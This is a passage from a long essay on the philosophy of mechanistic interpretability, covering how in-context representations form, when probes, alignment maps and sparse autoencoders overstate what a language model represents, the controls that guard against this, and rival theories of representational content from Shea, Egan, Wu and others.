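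*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, predicting "bird" the next time "apple" appears is always a valid step. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activation, and an induction head can use that information to make this prediction. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid intact. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to 30% and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%.

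Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a by-product, because the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. The arithmetic is easiest on a ring, where each word has two neighbours. Each word starts with a random vector of length 1, nearly at right angles to all the others. Adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each word's vector gives a cosine of 0.67 between adjacent words, 0.17 between words two steps apart, and about 0 between more distant words. The vectors then reflect the ring, although no step used a map of it. Arditi found that one such step was enough to produce a grid from random vectors. He acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the model's grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

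Other experiments suggest that copying exact pairs isn't the whole explanation. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden grid with four similar words at each position, such as four animals or four foods. Gemma-2-27B favoured valid steps on the grid even between words that had never followed each other in the prompt. Copying exact pairs couldn't produce this result, but a mechanism that treated similar words alike could. If "bread" had followed "dog" in the prompt, such a mechanism might predict "soup" after "cat".

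In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared prompts based on a grid with prompts based on a ring. When they transferred a late activation from one prompt to the other, the model predicted neighbours from the first prompt's graph, including pairs that the second prompt had never shown. They take this as evidence against pure copying and conclude that the model both copies from the prompt and represents the graph. But the first prompt may well have shown those pairs, so the activation could have carried over a prediction that copying had already produced. Their steering experiment avoids transferring a particular prediction by adding the average difference between grid and ring activations. This recovered 45% of the difference in the model's preferences, while random directions had almost no effect, but predictions for particular unseen pairs were much harder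 to steer.

The model makes little use of the arrangement beyond predicting the next step. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below. The activations reflected the grid, but the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid, and less often on larger ones. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Even predicting the next word became unreliable when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, although the arrangement was just as clear in the activations. Lepori and colleagues call the arrangement largely inert. Versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which reason in writing before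 they answer, did better with words in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

### Content without its own history

Training did not select for the new arrangement, because it formed within one prompt while the weights stayed fixed. If content requires a history of selection for each state, the arrangement has no content, even if the model uses it. But selection can favour a general rule. A honeybee's dance may signal a distance that no bee has signalled before, and it still has a meaning because selection shaped the rule that links dances to places. Training similarly favoured mechanisms that adapt to the text in the prompt, and a new state may get its function from the mechanism that produced it.

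That function depends on which mechanism it was. If Arditi is right, previous-token heads add a trace of "bird" to the activation for "apple" because the trace helps with copying. The activation then stands for something like "apple, just after bird", which is about the recent text. The grid appears when researchers average many such activations, and no single activation has to represent a position on it. The case that activations represent positions would be stronger if the model used distances on the grid, for example to find the word two rows below. Shea requires that the model exploit the grid, and the only evidence that it does is some effect on the next word. If resemblance alone were enough for representation, the averaged activations would represent the grid as soon as they mirrored it, even if no later layer used them.

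## Evidence that content can be ascribed too easily

Park and colleagues chose their grid of words before they looked at any activations. Researchers who choose what to compare only after seeing the activations can find a resemblance much more easily. The mathematician Max Newman made the basic point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know little about the physical world except its structure, meaning how unknown things stand to one another under unknown relations. Newman answered that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with the right number of members can have any structure we like.

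### Four activations and four cities

As with the three states and three cities earlier, we can match any four activations with any four cities if we are free to define the relation R between the activations. Suppose we pair *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* with Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille, which run from north to south. We can make R match "further north than" by defining it to hold from *a* to *b*, *c* and *d*, from *b* to *c* and *d*, and from *c* to *d*. The same R also matches "reigned before" if we pair the activations with four kings in the order of their reigns.

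O'Brien and Opie exclude such lists by requiring a physical relation. Suppose we accept only the order of the activations along a given direction, where *a* has the value 0.2, *b* 0.9, *c* 0.4 and *d* 0.7. We can still get a perfect match by pairing *b* with Lille, *d* with Paris, *c* with Lyon and *a* with Marseille. Any four different values have an order, so one of the 24 possible pairings will always fit. We therefore have to fix the pairing too, for example by requiring *a* to be the activation that a text about Lille produces. The match can then fail, and values unrelated to geography would pass only one time in 24.

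But researchers seldom look at just one direction. If they try 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one puts the cities in the right order is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. A program that searches for the best direction is practically guaranteed to succeed. Four activations in a 4,000-dimensional space are almost always linearly independent, so some direction gives them any four values we choose, including the exact latitudes of the cities. The same is true of 4,000 cities. So a linear probe's success on the cities it was trained on may mean nothing, and researchers have to test it on others.

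### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction can also have this problem, even though it tests a hypothesis by intervening on the network. In the earlier example about verbs, the hypothesis was that a single direction encoded whether the subject was singular or plural. The general method uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activation h into a new list of numbers, φ(h). Researchers assign some of these numbers to each variable of the hypothesized algorithm. They replace a variable's numbers with those from another input, then use the inverse of φ to turn the list back into an activation. If φ is a rotation, this swaps values along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any reversible function.

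Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom the test can't fail. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some φ makes every such swap in the network have the same effect as in the algorithm. The proof has five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
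- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

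The main idea of the proof is to use φ as a look-up table. We number all the inputs, so that "Yesterday the man" is 1 and "Today the men" is 2. Each input has its own activation, so φ can turn the first activation into the code (1, 1) and the second into (2, 2). The first entry stands for the subject's grammatical number, and the second is the spare. Replacing the first entry of (1, 1) with the first entry of (2, 2) gives (2, 1). No ordinary input has this code, so we can choose which activation the inverse of φ returns for it. The code identifies both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm would output "were" and choose an activation that makes the network output "were" too. There are always enough unused activations, because there are uncountably many activations and only countably many codes.

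In this construction, φ contains the algorithm's answers, and the network may have no state for whether the subject is singular or plural. A rival algorithm with different variables would also pass if it chose the right verbs, so a perfect score doesn't help us decide between two accounts of what the network represents. On a theory like Shea's, the problem is that the researcher's map exploits the correspondence and the network doesn't.

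To test whether such maps can be found as well as proved to exist, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. They gave Pythia models texts like "Anna and Ben went to the market. Ben gave a pear to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the researchers found perfect alignments for models of every size when the weights were still random.

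The theorem doesn't cover this case, since an untrained model doesn't solve the task. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out, and the model still gives a useless answer. The perfect score only shows that φ can produce the right answers when there is a swap. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the most complex maps reached more than 80% on an untrained network. But one algorithm for that task, which stores the first vector and compares it later, stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small to extract the vector.

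### What justifies a linear map?

A natural response is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers already use linear ones. In these experiments, the linear map behaved much as we would hope. With the 410-million-parameter model, its score was nearly perfect only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training. In the equal-vectors task, the linear map did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored its comparison results. With a non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared.

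Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss content that the network represents in some other way, but a map powerful enough to find that content may find any content we look for, whether or not the network represents it. We could justify linear maps by assuming that networks represent contents as directions, but then we couldn't use the results as evidence for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some representations are non-linear, for example in recurrent networks that store sequences. The circle of months is not a clear counterexample to the assumption, because a circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out.

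A better argument for linear maps, also used for linear probes, is that later layers can read a direction in a single step. This favours linear maps but doesn't rule out non-linear ones, since a later layer can also take a non-linear step. Linear maps can also be large. A rotation of 4,000 numbers has about 8 million free parameters, and in some cases a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust the linear results but say they can't justify this formally.

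We may not need to justify linearity in general if we can check whether a map fails where it should. A map that scores 100% on random weights can't show what training added, so a map that succeeds on trained weights but fails on random ones is more informative, whatever its form. We can also check whether a map transfers to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names, and it did badly on texts with different names. This test excludes the kind of map used in the proof, which is a look-up table and has no entries for inputs that its makers never considered.

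A map that passes these checks still may not identify a unique algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it.

### Interventions through dormant pathways

An intervention on a single direction can mislead as well. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that such an intervention may change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. A very small network illustrates how. Let *x* be −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and suppose that a layer holds three numbers,

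h = (x, 0, x).

Later layers prefer "are" to "is" by the score

2 × second number + third number.

The first number carries *x*, but nothing reads it. The second would affect the verb if it changed, but it is always zero, so its pathway is dormant. The third does all the work. Now consider the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third number entirely:

| | Activation | Score for "are" |
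|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Plural subject | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Singular, with the plural's value along **v** | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Singular, with the value along **v** set to zero | (−0.5, 0.5, −1) | 0 |

The network doesn't use **v** to carry the subject's grammatical number, although all the usual evidence suggests that it does. The swap produces exactly the plural's score, deleting the direction leaves the network with no preference between the verbs, and a probe that reads **v** would be right every time. The first number determines how far the swap moves the activation, but this movement affects the verb only through the second number, which never varies in normal use.

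Harding's "ablate" condition would catch this mistake, because the deletion does not reduce the confidence of a probe on the third number. Researchers could also swap the first two numbers separately. Neither swap has an effect, because nothing uses the first number and the second is zero for both inputs.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular evaluation methods, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causality is defined. The reply has some merit, since moving the activation along **v** does cause the network to choose "are". But as with steering, this doesn't show that **v** is the vehicle the network normally uses.

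### Readable features from random weights

Researchers using sparse autoencoders don't have to choose a candidate content in advance. They usually judge the results by how well a short label predicts when a feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether a good score on this measure shows that training produced the feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some of these versions they used the weights from before training, and for others they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

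A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then saw texts with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the label whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and there the scores fell almost to chance. The comparisons came out as follows:

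| Measure | Trained and random weights compared |
|---|---|
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | similar in many cases, especially in larger models |
| How well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations | broadly similar |
| How many different tokens a feature responds to | usually more with trained weights, and increasing in later layers |

For the last measure, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. A feature that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. When the model's weights were random, most features responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. But high entropy isn't enough to show that a feature is abstract, because the features found in the noise control had high entropy too.

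Random weights can yield readable features because the representations of words are already sparse. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so a feature for the word "Paris" can survive a random layer. In small experiments, random networks with non-linear steps sometimes made activations look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects explains their main result.

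The result doesn't hold everywhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, random weights gave noticeably lower label scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare as most words are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues the comparison with random baselines.

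The labels can still be true. A random network can have a direction that responds to the word "Paris", even though training didn't select it and no later layer uses it to predict anything sensible. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score for labels doesn't show that autoencoders find anything more in trained models than in random ones.

### One feature or many

The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, a feature from a smaller one often splits into several narrower features. For example, a feature for Paris might split into separate features for its football, politics and museums. All three labels may be accurate, but it doesn't follow that the network itself has three separate representations.

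For example, a larger dictionary divides the circle that Michaud and colleagues studied into more and smaller arcs, and the loss levelled off only once the dictionary had dozens of entries. If the circle were the one for the months, the same points might seem to show that the network represents seasons when the dictionary has four entries, and months when it has twelve.

Many near-identical directions may be a sign that the autoencoder has split a single continuous feature in this way. For example, if 24 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine of 0.97. But Michaud and colleagues found that when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoder didn't divide up the shape, and extra entries soon stopped helping. If the features of real networks vary like this, this cause of splitting may not matter much.

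Researchers could test whether a split affects the network's computation by swapping one narrow feature for another. If replacing the football feature with the museum feature makes "Louvre" more likely and "goal" less likely, the later layers respond to the difference. If nothing changes, the two features are probably parts of one vehicle.

### Agreement between models

Researchers may be too quick to conclude that an arrangement of representations comes from the world because separately trained models share it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. This would bear on the worry that language models represent only words, since an image model isn't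 trained to predict words.

To compare two such models, researchers can give one of them pictures and the other the captions. A popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of pictures in the first model with the similarities between the captions in the second. The pairing and the relation are fixed in advance, so Newman's objection doesn't apply directly. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated representations can also get high scores. For *n* pairs of independent random vectors with *d* numbers each, the expected score on the standard linear formula is roughly

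d / (n + d).

With 1,024 pairs, this is 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers, 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so their scores can rise even if the models have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a good match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

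Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled pairs, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(original score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score is below τ. A score of 0.85 looks impressive, but if τ is 0.80, the corrected score is only 0.25.

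They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, then measured how strongly the similarity scores rose with the ability of the language model:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation before correction | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all pairs of items) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (how well one set of points fits onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

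The last measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and calculates the percentage that match. By chance, about 1% would match, whatever the length of the activation vectors. Better models share more neighbours, but the distances between items don't match, even for nearby items. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models. They call their revised view the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with the same overall arrangement of items would also share neighbours. The researchers found little evidence of wider convergence, but they say this doesn't prove that there is none.

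Landau and Keren argue that even complete agreement between models would not establish what the models represent. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence fits a more modest conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' findings show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences.

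The connection with the disjunction problem seems looser than that, because shuffling the captions rules out agreement by chance, while the disjunction problem arises even when the agreement is real. Suppose an image model and a language model both place the Eiffel Tower near the Louvre and Notre-Dame. Both could be grouping things in Paris, famous buildings in France, or places that tourists photograph, and the neighbours would be the same. Human choices also shape both datasets, since people decide what to photograph and write about. Landau and Keren recommend studying what activations do for a model in particular tasks and what downstream systems extract from them.

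### Controls

Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy:

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| Some relation or direction always fits | Fix the relation and the pairing in advance, and test on new cases |
| A flexible map can align any algorithm | Use the same kind of map on an untrained network, and test it on new names |
| A swap works through a dormant pathway | Swap the parts of the direction separately, and check whether other probes still succeed |
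| Random networks yield readable features | Run the same autoencoder and labelling on random weights |
| Features split as the dictionary grows | Compare several dictionary sizes, and test whether later layers treat the parts differently |
| Similarity rises with width and depth | Shuffle the pairs and repeat every step of the analysis, including the choice of layers |

Control tasks can help evaluate alignment maps as well as probes. Sutter and colleagues mention that Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024.

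The choice of baseline also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as trained weights behaved more like trained networks than freshly initialized networks did. A method that beats only the freshly initialized network may therefore be detecting the size of the weights rather than anything the model learned. Ideally, researchers would use both baselines.

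A comparison with random weights can also lead researchers to dismiss a real representation. Some of the lasting features that Stecher and colleagues found were already weakly active before training. If a direction for the word "Paris" exists by chance and later layers learn to rely on it during training, its label might fit equally well before and after. Researchers would see the difference only by removing the direction from both networks and comparing the effect on their predictions.

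## What a successful explanation of content has to include

If the Paris direction passes all of these controls, researchers could be confident that the model uses it but still disagree about what would explain why it is about Paris. Some would want a causal account of the network, and others an account of how content began. Some philosophers think that once we know the causes, nothing about content remains to be explained.

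### The causal chain and what lies outside it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four requirements for an explanation in this field:

| Requirement | What the explanation must do | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | explain the output of the network itself, a probability for each next token | explanations of a whole chatbot, with its sampling, tools and written reasoning |
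| Ontic | refer to things that really exist | useful fictions and rules of thumb |
| Causal-mechanistic | follow the causes from input to output without gaps | correlations, general laws and explanations by purpose |
| Falsifiable | make predictions that could turn out wrong | claims that fit any result |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define "falsifiable", so the last row uses the usual sense, which comes from Karl Popper. Their ontic requirement is strict enough to exclude Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, which relies on the greater efficiency of the circuit that generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify that explanation as non-ontic because they regard efficiency as a hypothesised measure.

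An explanation should also match the network at every stage. It is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts are close to the network's real activations at every layer. Someone who thought the network for addition modulo 113 used a table of memorised sums would predict all its answers correctly, but would be wrong about the intermediate layers, where the network rotates points around circles.

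An account of why a model predicts "Louvre" could meet all four requirements. It might trace how attention heads carry information forward from "the Eiffel Tower", how an MLP then activates the Paris direction, and how later layers respond by raising the score of "Louvre". But we could give this whole account without mentioning the city. Saying that the direction stands for Paris relates it to something outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a representation corresponds to features of the input "and hence the external world". The octopus argument, however, is an objection to that step from the input to the world for a model trained only on text.

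A further difficulty is that most theories of content appeal to facts that can't count as mechanistic explanations by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard. Their standard excludes statistical explanations, on which X explains Y if P(Y | X) differs from P(Y), and Shea defines correlational information by the same inequality. It also excludes explanations by function, which teleosemantics depends on.

The best response is probably to separate two claims within a content ascription. The first is that later layers use the direction in a certain way, which is a claim about the model and can meet all four requirements. The second is that this use makes the direction about the city, which also depends on the texts and, on historical theories, on how training shaped the weights. On those theories, a network that got the same weights by chance would have no content, even though the same model-level explanation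 would apply to it. Similarly, we can't tell from a complete analysis of a coin's metal whether a mint or a forger made it. The main objection to the mechanistic standard is therefore that it is too narrow for content, though it suits the vehicle well.

We can, however, require the whole ascription to be falsifiable. If the direction stands for the city, then correcting some of its activity should improve the model's predictions, and a test could show that it doesn't. But if someone adds another alternative to the content each time the direction is active on a stray text, no result could count against the ascription.

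Even a mechanistic explanation depends partly on the person who wants it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation varies with a person's understanding and goals. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more detail than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The explanation also depends on the assumptions built into the tools. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels, but using one means assuming that features are sparse and linear and, in some popular designs, that weak activity rarely matters.

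They also concede that the field relies on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of what is important for the behaviour of systems like these. If a model relied on what they call alien concepts, which no human could grasp, it would still have a mechanism, but we could not label its features correctly.

### More than one good decomposition

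Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They find this assumption in a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, who write of "carving neural networks at their joints". If there were only one correct division, feature splitting would look like a failure, since a large dictionary and a small one couldn't both contain the true features. But biologists can describe both a neuron's firing and the ion channels that open and close when it fires. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and the second explains how the first works. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims may need different models of the same system. On this view, a good decomposition helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

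For example, a company that wants its chatbot to stop recommending Paris may need only one broad direction. A researcher who wants to know why the model confuses the Louvre with the Musée d'Orsay may need a feature for museums and perhaps one for each building. The two decompositions are compatible, like maps of France by region and by department.

It doesn't follow that content depends on the researcher's purpose. Her purpose determines which vehicle she asks about, but once she has chosen the museum feature, it is a matter of fact which texts activate it and what later layers do in response. The Paris direction's activity in the sentence about Priam's son, by contrast, is an error if the direction represents the city but correct if it represents the word. "The city" and "the word" are therefore conflicting answers rather than descriptions at different levels of detail. Pluralism about parts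 gives us no reason to accept both, and Williams and colleagues treat what fixes content as a separate question.

The strongest objection to Williams and colleagues' standard is that a decomposition can be useful for the wrong reasons. A direction that works only through a dormant pathway still lets us control the output, and a flexible enough map can make any algorithm fit. Williams and colleagues can reply that control is only one of their tests. Someone who took the dormant direction to be genuine would wrongly expect swapping its parts separately to have some effect. Pluralists need such tests as much as anyone, but several decompositions may pass them.

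They also think the field makes too little use of behaviour. Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds, whereas unexpected answers in unusual cases and patterns of failure can suggest which mechanism is at work. This evidence is especially helpful for determining content, because rival accounts of what a representation is about often differ over which cases are errors. For example, the *Iliad* calls Priam's son both "Paris" and "Alexandros". If a model confused him with the French city when a prompt called him "Paris" but never when it called him "Alexandros", the name would be the likely cause of the error, and researchers would know where in the network to look.

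### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan gives purposes a much larger role. She claims that treating a mental state as a representation doesn't commit us to a special relation between the state and what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. She also claims that we always attribute content for some practical purpose, as a gloss, meaning an informal characterisation.

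On her view, a complete theory of a cognitive capacity specifies the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical structures that carry out the algorithm. It also has what she calls an ecological component, which covers the system's normal environment and the correlations between its internal structures and things at a distance. These facts explain why computing that function leads to success in that environment. Adding that a structure represents something, such as the edge of an object, connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain and lets us classify the system's runs as accurate or mistaken.

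Egan's simplest example is a system that adds. We map its physical states to numbers so that whenever the states for 3 and 4 go in, the state for 7 comes out. The states then have what she calls mathematical content, but there is little point in asking whether they really represent those numbers. Her account also fits the small network that could equally be multiplying or adding, depending on what its tokens mean to us.

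Egan thinks a theorist may say that the internal state of a frog snapping at a fly represents a fly to explain the frog's place in its environment, food to explain its survival, or a small dark moving thing to explain how the mechanism works. By the same reasoning, once we know which texts activate the Paris direction and what later layers do with it, we may say that it represents the city or the word, depending on what we want to explain.

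Shea replies that we can choose between candidates by looking at causes, without appealing to anyone's interests. He imagines a rat that sets off from a place L in a maze and finds food. One of the rat's neurons fires at L, so the firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there and with the way things look from that spot. The rat reached the food because it started from L, so being at L helped cause the reward that reinforced the behaviour, while the dot played no part. Similarly, scales tip because of an object's mass rather than its volume, even when the two are correlated.

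His test counts against the word "Paris" as the content of the Paris direction. Activity along this direction lowered the loss when words like "Louvre" came next. A writer usually mentions the Louvre because she is writing about the city, not because she has already typed "Paris". So the word is like the dot on the floor, because it makes the topic more likely, but the topic leads to "Louvre". The test doesn't exclude "a text that is about to use the vocabulary of Paris", which is even more directly connected to the fall in the loss. Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind, since he thinks it may be unclear whether the frog's state is about flies or about flying, nutritious objects.

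Shea also argues that correlations can't explain why some of the things a system reliably does count as successes. This seems to be the most serious objection to the deflationary standard, because researchers want to know when a model has made a mistake. For Egan, a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. She could say that the model's users set the standard for accuracy, but then, as on the deployment view, two users could disagree about whether the same state is in error and both be right.

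Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that a toad's neurons do represent something, even though we may be unable to say exactly what. On this view, some attributions of content are better than others, because their plausibility depends on how the mechanism works and on its surroundings. Egan can agree that some are better, because on her view too the correlations rule out most candidates. They disagree about whether anything except our purposes determines which of the remaining candidates is correct. Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* also argues, against Egan, that content has an explanatory role.

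### Finding a vehicle without assuming a content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, attack a different part of Egan's position, her view that vehicles are real and their contents are a gloss. They reply that neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles without assigning contents. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with a stimulus or an action, suppose that it represents that thing, and then revise the supposed content and the vehicle together. They may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a neuron's signals instead of their rate, or a whole population of neurons instead of one cell. Mace and Roskies argue that content this important to the work belongs in the theory.

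Research on Othello-GPT followed this pattern closely, since changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" also led researchers to different vehicles.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that a provisional content can be a placeholder. A researcher may suppose that certain cells represent edges, use that assumption to find the structures involved, and change the description once she knows what the cells respond to. The things she correlates with the cells' activity help determine the content but aren't the content itself. For Othello-GPT, we could say, without using the word "represents", that a direction is active when the player about to move owns the disc on a certain square, and that later layers use it to predict legal moves.

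Sparse autoencoders give Egan's view some further support, because they produce candidate vehicles before anyone proposes a content. However, they also produce readable features from random networks. Researchers usually have to guess what a feature is for, and test the guess, to find out whether the trained network uses it or whether it is only a by-product. So Mace and Roskies seem right about how discovery works, though Egan also seems right that this doesn't settle what content is.

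Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, recommends setting that last question aside and asking what talk of representation does for scientists. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, used gears to calculate astronomical relationships. Researchers describe the gears in terms of the sun and moon because the heavens are a good model of how the gears turn. Likewise, we can use an Othello board as a model of what happens inside Othello-GPT. To call something a misrepresentation is to say that the system departs from the model in that case, which researchers may then ignore or study.

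Richmond's approach explains why such descriptions are worth having even if philosophers never agree on a definition. He denies that selection or design is necessary or sufficient for a representational explanation to succeed, although he thinks they make success more likely. The drawback is that training then explains why the board is a good model of the network, but doesn't help us decide which departures from the model are the network's errors.

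### What would be left to explain about acquisition

Even if content is only a gloss, nearly all the research on training remains useful. We can still ask why gradient descent produced a direction that responds to texts about Paris, which texts were responsible, and when later layers began to use that direction. Influence functions and crosscoders measure correlations and effects, so their results are the same whether or not content is a further fact beyond these.

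Theories like Shea's and Egan's treat the question of when a direction came to be about something differently. Suppose that a direction responds only to the word "Paris" at step 2,000 and to any text about the city by step 20,000. On a theory like Shea's, its content may have changed in between, perhaps at no exact moment. On Egan's, its correlations and uses changed, and researchers now have reason to describe it differently. There is then no date when it really started to be about the city, because the only further change is in how people describe it.

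### How could representation begin?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, by Yiling Wu, poses a problem that is meant to arise even on Egan's view. Something must make a physical system suitable for this kind of description in the first place, and we can ask how it came to be that way. Wu distinguishes three things that people call representation. Smoke carries natural information about fire. A network's activations are also statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data. A content-manipulable representation, the kind whose origin Wu wants explained, has three marks:

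- It is directed at something, and we identify it by what it is directed at and not only by its physical properties.
- Later processing is sensitive to what it is about, and not just to its position among other states.
- It can be wrong, and its being wrong is a failure by the system's own organisation, not only in the eyes of an observer.

Suppose we explain how a system first acquired such a state, R, by saying that selection favoured R because it guided behaviour. According to Wu, a system that uses a state as a guide already has some representational organisation, R*. If we explain R* in the same way, we need R**, and so on. Calling R* innate only moves the question to the animal's ancestors. If we stop at a physical description, we haven't explained why the physical states represent anything. Geneticists could take genes for granted when they explained inheritance because genes weren't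 what they were explaining, but nobody could explain the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

Wu finds the same pattern in five traditions, including teleosemantics and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input. Wu claims that these theories put off the question, not that it has no answer. An adequate theory would have to meet two conditions. It must not use concepts that presuppose that the system has such representations before the transition (non-presupposition). Within those limits, it must also make the transition intelligible instead of only describing its start and end (transition intelligibility).

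Wu cites Dretske's account of learning as evidence of the difficulty, because it presupposes a suitable causal and functional architecture. Before Dretske's animal learns to reach for the peanut, it does need an internal state that the light causes, an ability to reach, and a connection between the two that a reward can strengthen, but none of these has to be about anything. Wu could object that we still don't know why the state comes to represent the peanut instead of merely causing a movement. Dretske's answer is that the state now causes the movement because of what it indicated. We may reject his theory of what representation is, but he doesn't need an earlier representation to explain how this one began.

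Wu objects to Shea's theory on similar grounds, since on that theory a state has content only as part of a suitable system. But the rest of the system need not meet Shea's conditions before the state does. Nobody can be a husband without a spouse, yet two people can become spouses at the same moment. Similarly, an internal state and its use in a task may come to satisfy Shea's conditions together. A theory of content doesn't by itself explain how that happens. In his replies to reviewers, Shea says that such a theory should explain what a system represents given how it is configured, and that why it is configured that way is a separate question. For neural networks, answering that question requires a theory of learning.

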